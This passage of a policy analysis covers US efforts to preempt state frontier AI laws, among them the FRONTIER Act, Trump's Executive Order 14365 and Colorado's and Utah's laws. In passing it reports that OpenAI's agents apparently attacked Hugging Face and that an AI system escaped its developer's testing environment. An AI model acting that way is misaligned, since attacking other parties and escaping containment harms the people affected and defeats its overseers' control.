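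Republicans outside Washington made those defections easy. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to drop the moratorium, and 40 attorneys general from both parties had already written against the House version. Many of these officials had state laws to defend, on subjects such as sexual deepfakes and insurers' use of algorithms. Child-safety groups, including Common Sense Media, campaigned against the moratorium. Republicans found their argument hard to dismiss, because Congress had still not passed its own online safety law for children and the moratorium would have stopped states from acting instead.

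Reconciliation spared the leadership from finding 60 votes, but it had another drawback for the ban's supporters. The Byrd rule keeps out provisions without a real budgetary purpose, so they could hardly have offered people who wanted AI rules a federal safety law in exchange. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, when Congress has preempted state law in the past, it has usually put a substantive federal rule in its place.

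Supporters of preemption had a precedent for barring state laws without a federal replacement. According to the Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, they often cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act, which barred certain state taxes on the internet. Congress passed it in 1998 as a three-year measure, extended it repeatedly and made it permanent in 2016. The act covered a much narrower subject than AI, but its history gives state lawmakers a good reason to distrust any pause that Congress calls temporary.

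### The defence bill

Republican leaders tried again in November 2025 through the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly bill that sets defence policy. Members of both parties want it to pass, so it often carries unrelated measures. Trump supported the effort and declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of 50 state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

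Unlike a reconciliation bill, the defence bill needs 60 votes to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, so supporters of preemption needed Democratic votes, but they had no agreed federal standard to offer. Thirty-six attorneys general wrote to oppose preemption, and in early December Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans would look for another place for it. Congress passed the defence bill without it. Later that month Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which a later section covers.

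Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group that supports preemption, concluded that preemption would need a bipartisan compromise even with all three branches of the federal government involved. He was conceding that White House pressure had not been enough.

### From a ban to an exchange

The White House sent Congress a legislative framework on 20 March 2026, asking for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to Just Security, a legal journal, the White House most wanted to displace state laws that require frontier developers to report on safety or make them potentially liable for catastrophic harm. The framework would have spared generally applicable laws, but Just Security warned that courts would have to decide what that meant for AI, perhaps in ways legislators did not expect. For example, a negligence law that covers every manufacturer is plainly general, but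 one that adds a special test for AI may not be.

The Computer & Communications Industry Association welcomed the framework. The Electronic Privacy Information Center called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems", Broadband Breakfast reported.

According to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Representative Obernolte, who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. He persuaded Representative Trahan after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April. She wrote that the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks had motivated her. On 4 June they published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. In an accompanying article, quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), they argued that AI policy "can only be built to last if it's written by both parties".

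In exchange for preemption, the draft would have imposed federal duties on frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They would have had to publish a safety framework and hire licensed auditors every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that already tests models with companies' consent, would have received $100 million a year and the power to write binding rules. The sponsors borrowed much of this from state laws, and Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the frontier provisions as closely tracking SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

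For three years, the draft bill would not have let states "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" any law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to text quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still have regulated what happened after a developer deployed a model. Broadband Breakfast reported that the federal transparency and audit duties would also expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

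Bullock, a lawyer who works on catastrophic AI risk, called the draft the best federal safety framework anyone had proposed, but thought it would do more harm than good as written. He objected mainly to the phrase "specifically regulating". No earlier preemption statute uses it, and he expected courts to consider what a state law does as well as what it claims to do. For example, federal law bars states from regulating slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain pig meat because the ban effectively regulated them.

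By the same logic, a state rule for chatbots could count as regulating development if a company could comply only by retraining its model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against building AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material, and might displace several states' child-safety rules for chatbots. He would have accepted the federal safety law if it had displaced only the states' frontier safety laws.

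On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states made a similar objection in a letter, warning that the industry would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court", according to Broadband Breakfast. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, also opposed the draft. Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported it, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The co-chairs of a House Democratic commission on AI, including Ted Lieu, said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Lieu had led an earlier bipartisan AI task force with Obernolte.

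### What changed in the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan then split the draft into smaller bills. They put the safety provisions into the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which they introduced on 23 July with the same four co-sponsors, two from each party. OpenAI had just found that its agents had probably carried out the attack on Hugging Face. The announcement from Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, quoted a supporter who cited an AI system's escape that week from its developer's testing environment.

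Several federal duties became stricter. The draft gave companies 15 days to report a safety incident, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), whereas the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) gives them 72 hours. The act counts any theft of a frontier model's weights as an incident, even if nobody is hurt. It would also require the largest developers to undergo continuous assessment by a licensed verifier, which would judge whether their safety measures were adequate and whether they followed their own frameworks.

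The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, a power that no state has. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violations would be a crime.

Companies have their own reason to want this section. In June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 model. In practice, Bullock wrote, this meant withdrawing the model from the public. Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk only through the bill's own procedure, which requires written findings and a hearing.

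The revised preemption clause covers a narrower subject but no longer has a time limit. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* welcomed some of the revisions but criticised the lack of an expiry date and of any provision for whistleblowers.

### Reading Section 9(b)

Section 9(b) bars a state from adopting or enforcing any requirement that "imposes new substantive obligations on artificial intelligence developers" in three areas: disclosure of catastrophic risks and how a developer manages them, third-party audits and verification, and incident reports to government.

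The word "new" could mean adopted after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive because it is already in force. The bill no longer has the draft's phrase "continue in effect", which supports that reading. "New" could also mean additional to the federal duties, so that a state requirement matching the federal one would survive. But Rep. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. A sponsor's summary does not bind a judge, but it would help a company argue that California could no longer enforce SB 53.

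The table assumes that courts accept the sponsors' reading and applies it to SB 53's main duties for large developers.

| SB 53 duty | Under Section 9(b) | Federal replacement | When the replacement starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Preempted | Publish a framework that meets federal minimum requirements | Within a year of enactment |
| Follow the framework | Unclear, because this is not disclosure | Follow it, with a yearly independent audit | Within a year |
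| Publish risk assessments for new models | Preempted | A similar public report | On enactment |
| Report incidents within 15 days | Preempted | Report within 72 hours | When the reporting channel opens, due within 180 days |
| Report imminent danger within 24 hours | Preempted | Tell law enforcement within 24 hours | On enactment |
| Send the state regular summaries of internal-use risk | Preempted | Send them to the Commerce Department | When the reporting channel opens, due within 180 days |
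| Protect whistleblowers | Apparently untouched | None | Not applicable |

Once fully in effect, the FRONTIER Act would be stronger than SB 53 on almost every point compared. A company can comply with SB 53 with a weak framework, and Bullock calls xAI's framework barebones. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new under secretary at the Commerce Department would set minimum requirements and review them every year.

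The bill's transition from state to federal rules is much weaker. Section 9 has no start date of its own, so it would take effect as soon as the president signed the bill. If that happened on 1 March 2027, California could no longer make a company publish its framework from that day, but the federal duty to have one might not begin until March 2028. Companies might have no office to send ordinary incident reports to until late August 2027. The largest developers' duty to use verifiers would begin later still, a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first verifier with room for a client. ARI made the same complaint about timing. The sponsors could fix the problem with one sentence delaying preemption until the federal duties began.

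#### What the savings clauses protect

Section 9(c) would let states keep four kinds of law: generally applicable laws that don't target AI developers, rules for the businesses and people who use AI, laws protecting minors, and rules for the state's own purchase and use of AI. The last could be more useful than it looks because a state might refuse to buy AI from any company that doesn't undergo an audit, though this would only work on companies that want to sell to the state.

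The clause on using AI lets states regulate deployment only if they place no substantive obligations on developers over "model development, training, evaluation, or release". The FRONTIER Act would impose no duties on a company that trains a small medical chatbot, far below the 10^26 threshold, and sells it to hospitals. Yet Section 9 defines a developer as anyone who builds or owns an AI model, and its third area covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model" without limiting them to catastrophic ones. A state could therefore make the hospital report that the chatbot had harmed a patient, but might not be able to make the company do so. A court could avoid this result by relying on the heading, which refers to frontier AI. The text supports ARI's fear that the drafting would reach patient and consumer safety laws.

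Section 9(b) is also narrower than its critics suggest, because none of its three areas clearly covers a ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one in SB 1047. On a literal reading, a state could still pass such a ban and let its attorney general enforce it, since the ban is not a disclosure duty, an audit or an incident report. A requirement for a licence or outside certification before release would fall under the second area. Developers would argue that any state ban conflicts with the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers and is therefore impliedly preempted. That argument might succeed, but it would be harder to win than one based on the express preemption clause.

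### The case for one national standard

Complying with 50 different laws costs more than complying with one, and small companies can least afford the lawyers. CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. Its chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated that federal preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035.

That figure depends heavily on Wagener's assumption that preemption would speed up AI adoption. About $561 billion of it, or 94 per cent, is the extra tax revenue he expects as a result, Broadband Breakfast reported. If preemption sped up adoption by half as much as he assumes, and the extra revenue fell in proportion, the total would drop to about $320 billion. If state laws barely affect adoption, most of the saving disappears. The estimate also covers state AI regulation in general, so it offers little guidance on the value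 of replacing three similar frontier safety laws that apply only to a few very large companies.

Bullock makes a stronger argument for federal rules, based mainly on the federal government's greater capacity rather than on compliance costs. Illinois requires audits, but companies choose and pay their auditors, so auditors will compete by being lenient. Preventing this takes an agency that can license auditors, check them for conflicts of interest and revoke bad auditors' licences. He doubts that any state has the staff for this, whereas the Commerce Department has run complex regulatory programmes for decades. He also thinks that only the federal government could handle a serious national security emergency involving AI, and that it needs to build expertise before one happens.

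A national rule is also a better regulatory floor because it binds every frontier developer in the country, while three states can bind only companies that want customers there. Supporters add that Californians shouldn't set policy for the other 49 states. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who co-sponsored the bill, warned that a patchwork of laws would let America fall behind China, according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

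Some of the industry has moved towards supporting federal duties. On 9 September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*, 2026). Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat from Silicon Valley, said that large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). OpenAI had already argued, in opposing SB 1047, that AI was a federal matter. Its request for binding rules still has some significance, coming after a summer in which its own agents attacked another company. But a company can want a national rule mainly because it would displace stricter state ones, so a better test is whether the company would accept a federal minimum that states could exceed.

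### The case for leaving the states free

The states' defenders point out that California, New York and Illinois have passed binding frontier safety laws, while Congress has passed none. Brad Carson, ARI's president, described state lawmakers as a backstop while Congress "has stalled on creating guardrails". Without SB 53 and its successors, Obernolte and Trahan would have had no model to copy, and the industry would have had much less reason to negotiate.

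A duty can also be harder to remove when several states impose it. Suppose each of the three state laws had a 1 in 3 chance of repeal over the next five years, and the risks were independent. A company operating nationally would escape a duty common to all three only if all three were repealed, a 1 in 27 chance. If a single federal law with the same odds of repeal replaced them, the chance would be 1 in 3. Real risks are not independent, because the same companies lobby in every capital and one act of Congress can displace all the state laws at once. A federal statute may also be harder to repeal than a state one, because repeal normally takes the House, 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign. The same requirements make federal laws hard to pass.

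Weak enforcement is therefore the greater danger under a federal law, and the FRONTIER Act leaves room for it. The Commerce Secretary appoints the under secretary who would write the rules, and Bullock notes that the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, has signalled scepticism about AI safety concerns. The under secretary could raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing, only Congress could extend the law to them, and states still could not add their own reporting duties.

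State attorneys general could enforce the federal rules, which is the bill's best safeguard against a passive administration. But they would have to opt in under regulations that the under secretary "may" write. If the US attorney general brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to stop, and a lenient federal settlement could end it permanently.

Bullock's worry about timing applies even to a well-run federal regime. State laws have proved much easier to pass than federal ones, so broad preemption could lock in "a good-but-ultimately-inadequate 2026 governance framework" while models keep improving. The draft's expiry date would at least have forced Congress to revisit the question, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced has no such date.

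### Trahan's floor and the state of the bill

The revised outline that Trahan published on 19 November addresses much of this criticism by switching to floor preemption. The switch would have a limited effect on existing state laws. California's 15-day deadline for reporting incidents would still give way to the federal 72-hour deadline, which New York's law already matches. Illinois's yearly compliance audits resemble those in the bill. The switch would mainly protect future state laws, such as one requiring more frequent audits or extending incident reporting to smaller developers.

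*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would have to disclose any recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to develop further AI largely without people, and have it audited. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him. CCIA was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted in support of the earlier July version. A federal floor would still allow stricter state laws, which CCIA's members want Congress to prevent.

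In September Obernolte was still hoping for a committee hearing in November and a combined package ready for a House vote in December. Eleven other bills from the June draft had cleared the House Science Committee by then, but none had reached the floor. An early September copy of LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows no action on the FRONTIER Act after its referral to committee on 23 July. As of 1 December, Trahan was still rewriting the bill and had not released the full text.

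This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then lapses. Democrats will control both chambers in the next one, which improves the prospects for a federal floor that states could exceed. But with 56 Senate seats they will still need Republican votes to overcome a filibuster, and Trump could veto the bill. Supporters of a federal ceiling on state rules will need Democratic votes in both chambers. Unless one side gives way, the state laws will remain in force, and their opponents can still attack them by other means.

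## Executive action against AI rules: Biden's order, Trump's order and Colorado's law

While frontier AI bills stalled in Congress, two presidents acted by executive order. In 2023 President Biden required frontier developers to report to the federal government. President Trump revoked that order on the first day of his second term, and in December 2025 he signed one against state AI laws. The order could not override those laws by itself, but by mid-May 2026, under pressure from his administration, the Utah Senate had let a frontier AI bill die and Colorado had replaced its AI act.

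### Biden's reporting duty

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (*EO 14110*, Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) gave the commerce secretary 90 days to impose a binding duty on companies developing, or intending to develop, "dual-use foundation models", meaning powerful general-purpose models that could endanger national security. No other binding federal duty has been aimed at frontier developers as a group.

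These companies had to report their training plans, who possessed a model's weights, and how they protected the training and the weights against attackers. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the government had written guidance on such tests, companies had to report the results of any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, attempts to influence events, and the model's ability to copy itself. The section did not ban the release of a model that did badly in the tests.

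The duty covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold California and New York later adopted, and models trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second had to report each cluster's location and computing power. At full speed, a cluster of that size would reach 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

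A president needs authority from Congress to impose duties on private companies. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, which the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, describes as a Cold War-era law giving presidents powers to ensure the nation's defence. He justified the reporting mandate as a way to verify that the country would have a continuous supply of safe and reliable AI, including for national defence. Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order* cited a White House spokesperson's statement that the mandate would be enforceable and apply to all future commercial AI models in the US. A company could have argued in court that Congress passed the act to secure military supplies, and that test results for a commercial chatbot had little to do with that purpose.

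The argument lost its importance on 20 January 2025. Trump revoked Biden's order that day, along with a batch of Biden's other measures, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The duty had lasted less than 15 months, and Trump did not need a vote in Congress to end it. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so a later president could use it again.

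The closest federal substitute since then is voluntary. In Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, Trump asked developers to let the government examine their most capable new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners, such as infrastructure companies, received them. Officials test models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones this covers, whereas Biden's order also covered biological weapons and self-replication. The Congressional Research Service warns that there could be gaps if major developers decline to take part.

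### What Trump ordered in December 2025

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025, after Congress had left preemption out of the yearly defence bill. In the order, he complains that companies face 50 different regimes, that some states regulate beyond their borders, and that state laws increasingly make companies "embed ideological bias" in models. He names one state law as an example, Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. He then assigns tasks to several departments and agencies.

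| Instrument | Due | Position by December 2026 | What would still have to happen before a state law lost its force |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Litigation Task Force at the Justice Department | 10 January 2026 | Created 9 January | A court rules against the law |
| Commerce Department list of "onerous" state laws | 11 March 2026 | Apparently unpublished | The list has no legal effect of its own |
| Loss of some broadband money for states on the list | 11 March 2026 | Rules still missing at the end of September | The state gives way to keep the money |
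| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proceeding on a national reporting standard | 90 days after the list | Apparently not yet due | The FCC adopts a standard that survives in court |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) statement on deception | 11 March 2026 | Proposed 1 July, not final | A court accepts the FTC's theory |
| Recommendation for a federal law | No date | Framework sent to Congress in March | Congress passes a statute |

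### The Litigation Task Force

Attorney General Pam Bondi created the Task Force in a memo to staff on 9 January 2026. According to CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations*, it draws on the Civil Division, the solicitor general's office and the department's senior leadership, and consults the White House on which laws to challenge. Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* (2026) notes that its creation did not change anyone's legal obligations. The Task Force has to persuade a judge separately for each law it challenges.

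Trump suggested two main grounds for its cases. One is that existing federal regulations preempt a state's law. This is a weak argument against the frontier safety laws, because there are hardly any federal rules on frontier AI for them to conflict with. Trump weakened it further by revoking Biden's order. If the Commerce Department still ran a mandatory reporting system, federal lawyers could at least argue that California's reports interfered with it.

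The other ground is that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade between the states, and courts infer from this that a state may not discriminate against out-of-state business or burden it excessively. But in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) the Supreme Court rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. A state that sets conditions for AI sold to its residents can rely on that case.

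A free speech challenge may be more dangerous to the frontier laws. Trump told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that make companies disclose information in breach of the First Amendment, and the laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require companies to publish and report information. Courts usually allow governments to require plain factual disclosures from businesses, but in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) a federal appeals court sided with Musk's social media company against a California law that made platforms report how they moderated hate speech and other disputed content. California would have a good answer, because a summary of tests for weapons risks is much closer to a factual disclosure than a company's view of what counts as hate speech.

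The department's known interventions have concerned other kinds of law. Besides joining xAI's suit in Colorado, it filed a statement of interest in August 2026 supporting xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" tools, according to Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026). Such a statement lets the government give its view without becoming a party. *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026) reports that in November the department set up what appears to be a separate group to coordinate its criminal and civil cases involving AI. At the end of that month, Broadband Breakfast still listed as an open question whether the Litigation Task Force would win a court ruling before Congress wrote a statute.

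### The list and the broadband money

The Commerce Department's list of onerous state laws was meant to give the Task Force targets and determine which states would lose money. It was due by 11 March 2026. Broadband Breakfast's summary of a year of federal attempts to override state AI laws includes an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement, but no list. If Commerce did publish one, it drew little attention. The FCC's proceeding also depends on the list, since the FCC's 90 days start only when it is published. That proceeding would otherwise be the order's most direct threat to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, because its purpose is a federal reporting and disclosure standard that overrides conflicting state laws. But it is doubtful that a communications regulator has the power to set such a standard for AI developers.

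The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) programme, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet. About $21 billion remains now that the states have finished their construction plans. Trump ordered that states on the Commerce list get none of the "non-deployment" funds, which can pay for uses such as workforce training and telehealth. These funds make up most of the grant in some states. New Hampshire received $18.6 million for construction and has nearly $200 million left for other uses, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026).

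As of 30 September 2026 the administration had not issued the rules. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told senators in April to expect them within a couple of months, and Arielle Roth, who runs the programme, said in June that they would come that summer. Six senators from both parties then wrote to demand them. Without rules or a list, the administration had no settled basis for denying a state money over its AI law. Even so, a legislator in a state waiting for $200 million had a reason to avoid drawing attention with an AI bill.

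States could also challenge the condition. Congress controls federal spending, and Trump's order withholds the funds "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law", so a court could decide that the law allows little withholding. A state could point out that the Senate had refused to tie a moratorium to money from the same programme.

The administration has used the programme to press for concessions on other laws. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that, in October 2026, Governor Newsom had until 1 November to accept a $1.42 billion broadband grant whose terms would stop California from enforcing its internet regulations for 14 years. Those regulations include the state's net neutrality law, and the administration wanted grant recipients exempted from it throughout California, Roth (2026) reported in Broadband Breakfast. In his AI order,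 Trump told agencies to consider a similar condition for grants in general, under which states would sign a binding agreement not to enforce their AI laws while the funding lasts.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices. Trump gave the agency 90 days to explain when that ban preempts state laws that require changes to an AI model's "truthful outputs". On 1 July 2026, nearly four months late, the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to publish a proposed policy statement for comment.

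The FTC argues that AI companies lead their customers, openly or by implication, to believe that a chatbot will try to give the most accurate and useful answer it can, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards an ideological goal deceives them. According to National Law Review's *Caught in the Middle* (2026), the FTC adds that obeying a state law is no excuse, since Congress wrote no such exception into the FTC Act. The FTC (2026) concluded that a state law requiring such steering is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

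The conflict is hard to find, because the FTC accepts that a company can avoid liability by telling users what it is doing. According to Mondaq's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy And Preemption Of State AI* (2026), the notice must be prominent and lasting, and a line in the terms of service might not be enough. But a company that adjusts its model to satisfy a state and clearly tells users so has obeyed both governments. The FTC would then have to show that the state law obstructs what Congress wanted, which is difficult when Congress has passed no law on AI bias.

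In *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, Moriarty (2026) found no meaningful argument for preemption in the statement. He also sees a problem with the claim that selling a chatbot implies a promise of neutrality. In its *International Harvester* case, the FTC refused to treat a manufacturer's mere silence about a danger as deception, saying that this would expand the concept "virtually without limits". He notes that if the new theory did hold, the FTC could use it against AI companies over many other matters, such as misuse of personal data, even though the order behind the statement was meant to lighten regulation.

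EPIC, a civil liberties group, objected in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) that the FTC was trying to bypass Congress, which had repeatedly refused to preempt state AI laws. It argued that a company doesn't deceive consumers by complying with a consumer protection law, and is more likely to be deceiving them if it ignores one. EPIC goes too far when it suggests that no administrative action could preempt state law, since some regulations can. But its argument holds for the FTC's policy statement, which announces how the agency intends to enforce the law and doesn't bind a court or a state.

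The comment period on the FTC's proposed statement closed on 31 July. By early September the FTC had not adopted a final version or said when it would, according to PYMNTS's *The FTC Is Coming for AI's Honesty Problem*. Broadband Breakfast still described the statement as proposed at the end of November. Even a final statement would have little effect on the frontier safety laws. SB 53 requires developers to publish their safety plans and report incidents, and neither duty changes how a model answers a question.

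Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that the FTC's pushback centred on a Colorado law the state had already repealed.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's SB 24-205, passed in 2024, addressed discrimination, not biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control over a model. It covered modest programs that ranked job applicants but set no special duties for companies that trained the largest models. What happened to it is therefore only indirect evidence about frontier safety laws.

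The act covered "high-risk" systems, those that were a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, education and health care. Developers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful treatment or effects that disfavour people because of characteristics such as race, sex, age or disability. They also had to tell their customers, the public and the state attorney general how they evaluated and reduced this risk. Employers, lenders and other organisations that used the systems ("deployers") needed a risk management policy, a yearly impact assessment and a yearly review. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes these duties and an exemption for systems that widen a pool of applicants to increase diversity or redress past discrimination.

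Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat, had doubts about the act from the beginning. He signed it in May 2024 with a letter urging legislators to improve it before it took effect in February 2026. In August 2025 legislators met in a special session, failed to agree on a rewrite, and postponed the start to 30 June 2026. They agreed to this delay more than three months before Trump signed his order.

#### The two complaints

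xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, in federal court on 9 April 2026. It argued that the act violated the First Amendment by forcing it to change what its chatbot Grok tells people, and by compelling disclosures. It also claimed that Colorado was regulating beyond its borders, because the act applied to any system affecting a single Colorado resident, wherever the developer had built it.

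On 24 April the Justice Department (2026) announced that it had moved to join the case, and the court later allowed it to. In its complaint, the department relied on the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection and did not claim that a federal law had displaced Colorado's. It objected to making companies prevent "disparate impact", in which a neutral-looking practice unintentionally harms one group more than others. It also objected to the exemption for diversity, which it regarded as permission to discriminate. Harmeet Dhillon, who heads the department's Civil Rights Division, accused Colorado of coercing companies into producing harmful products that advanced a "radical, far left worldview".

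The department's argument against the exemption was probably its stronger one, since the Supreme Court had ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023. Its objection to disparate-impact duties was much more ambitious, because federal employment law has long allowed workers to challenge neutral practices that have a disparate impact. A ruling for the department could therefore have unsettled far more than AI regulation.

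Polis signed a replacement law on 14 May, before any judge had decided the case. xAI had sued five weeks earlier, and the Justice Department had intervened less than three weeks earlier.

#### What the replacement changed

Broadband Breakfast describes the new law as notice-based, meaning it relies mainly on telling people when an AI system is involved instead of making companies test and assess the system. EPIC said the replacement removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The earlier law required deployers to look for discrimination every year, whether or not anyone had complained. Under a notice-based law, applicants are more likely to have to find discrimination themselves, and a rejected applicant can't see how the system treats other applicants.

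The original act created its own duty of reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination, whereas under the new one systems are judged by existing federal and state civil rights laws, according to Moriarty. Companies therefore have less reason to fear that Colorado will punish them for something that other laws allow.

Developers keep some responsibility under the revised law, which explicitly makes them liable for discriminatory outcomes that customers cause with their products, as National Law Review explains. The FTC still objects to this provision, arguing that it tempts companies to put equity ahead of accuracy without telling users. If Colorado's legislators had only wanted to satisfy the federal government, they would probably have left it out.

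#### The suit or the opposition at home

Much of the pressure behind the result came from inside Colorado and predated the involvement of xAI and the Justice Department. The governor had asked for changes two years earlier. Legislators had already tried to rewrite the act and had given themselves until June 2026 to try again. Colorado's regular session lasts no more than 120 days and ends by the middle of May, so even without a lawsuit, they had to change the act that spring or let it take effect.

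The content of the rewrite is also consistent with pressure from opponents within Colorado. If the Justice Department's complaint had been the main worry, legislators could have just deleted the diversity exemption and narrowed the definition of discrimination. They also cut testing requirements, which cost businesses time and money but had little to do with equal protection.

The suits may still have helped the rewrite. They gave its supporters a deadline that nobody could postpone, and they weakened the bargaining position of those who wanted to keep the original act, who risked losing all of it in court. Weiser had promised in January to go to court if the administration punished Colorado, and he said the president had no "free-standing authority" to challenge state AI laws, according to MS NOW's *Justice Department launches "task force" to attack state regulation of AI*. But he could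 defend only the law that the legislature left in place. On this evidence, Colorado would probably have weakened its act in 2026 anyway, and the litigation made it easier to do so quickly.

### Utah's HB 286

The Utah bill is a better test of federal pressure on frontier safety rules because it resembled SB 53. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and it would have let whistleblowers sue. Companies whose chatbots had at least a million monthly users and could foreseeably be accessed by minors would also have had to publish a child protection plan.

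The White House called the bill "unfixable" in a letter to Utah's Senate majority leader dated 12 February 2026, a month before Commerce's list of onerous laws was due. The letter contained no legal threat that depended on a court, and the White House offered no amendment that would have made the bill acceptable. Colorado's legislators could bargain over the text, but Utah's had to either defy a president of their own party or drop the bill.

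The letter is hard to reconcile with Trump's executive order, in which he promised that the administration would not ask Congress to preempt otherwise lawful state laws on child safety. A bill limited to child protection might have fared better, but the White House did not invite Utah to pass that part separately. The White House seems to have objected to any state duties on frontier developers.

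The evidence of federal influence is stronger in Utah than in Colorado, although state legislatures drop bills for many reasons and the Utah Senate did not vote on this one's merits. The bill had passed its House committee without dissent, and the White House had sent specific written objections to the person with the most control over the Senate's agenda. Sponsoring the bill does not seem to have hurt Doug Fiefia with his own voters, since he unseated a sitting state senator in June.

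### Threats against court rulings

Nearly a year after Trump signed his order, threats had done more than court rulings to weaken state AI rules. One frontier bill died after a White House letter, and Colorado dropped its act's testing duties while a suit was pending. Neither the Task Force nor the FTC's theory had led to a ruling by late November.

Overall, the order did not stop states from regulating AI. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, though on condition that legislators narrow it, and Illinois added compulsory audits in July. By that month EPIC had counted around 1,400 state AI bills, more than the roughly 1,200 in all of 2025. Some legislators may have decided not to introduce bills, and nobody can count those decisions. But the visible record suggests that pressure worked where an official who could block or rewrite the rule already had a reason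 to give way. Polis disliked his state's act, and Utah's Republican leaders had a Republican White House to consider. Hochul and Pritzker had much less to gain from pleasing Trump.

A legal threat also lasts longer if no court rules on it. If a judge had upheld Colorado's act against the claim that it compelled speech, other states could have cited the decision and would have worried less about the next letter from Washington. Colorado replaced the act before any such ruling, so xAI and the Justice Department can make most of the same arguments against another state without a ruling against them. The Minnesota case could be the first in which a court has to answer some of those arguments.

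Companies that delayed complying with Colorado's act benefited. Those that prepared for February 2026 could have waited until June, and those that prepared for June spent money on assessments that the state may no longer require. This experience gives companies less reason to hire staff early for Illinois's audits in 2028.

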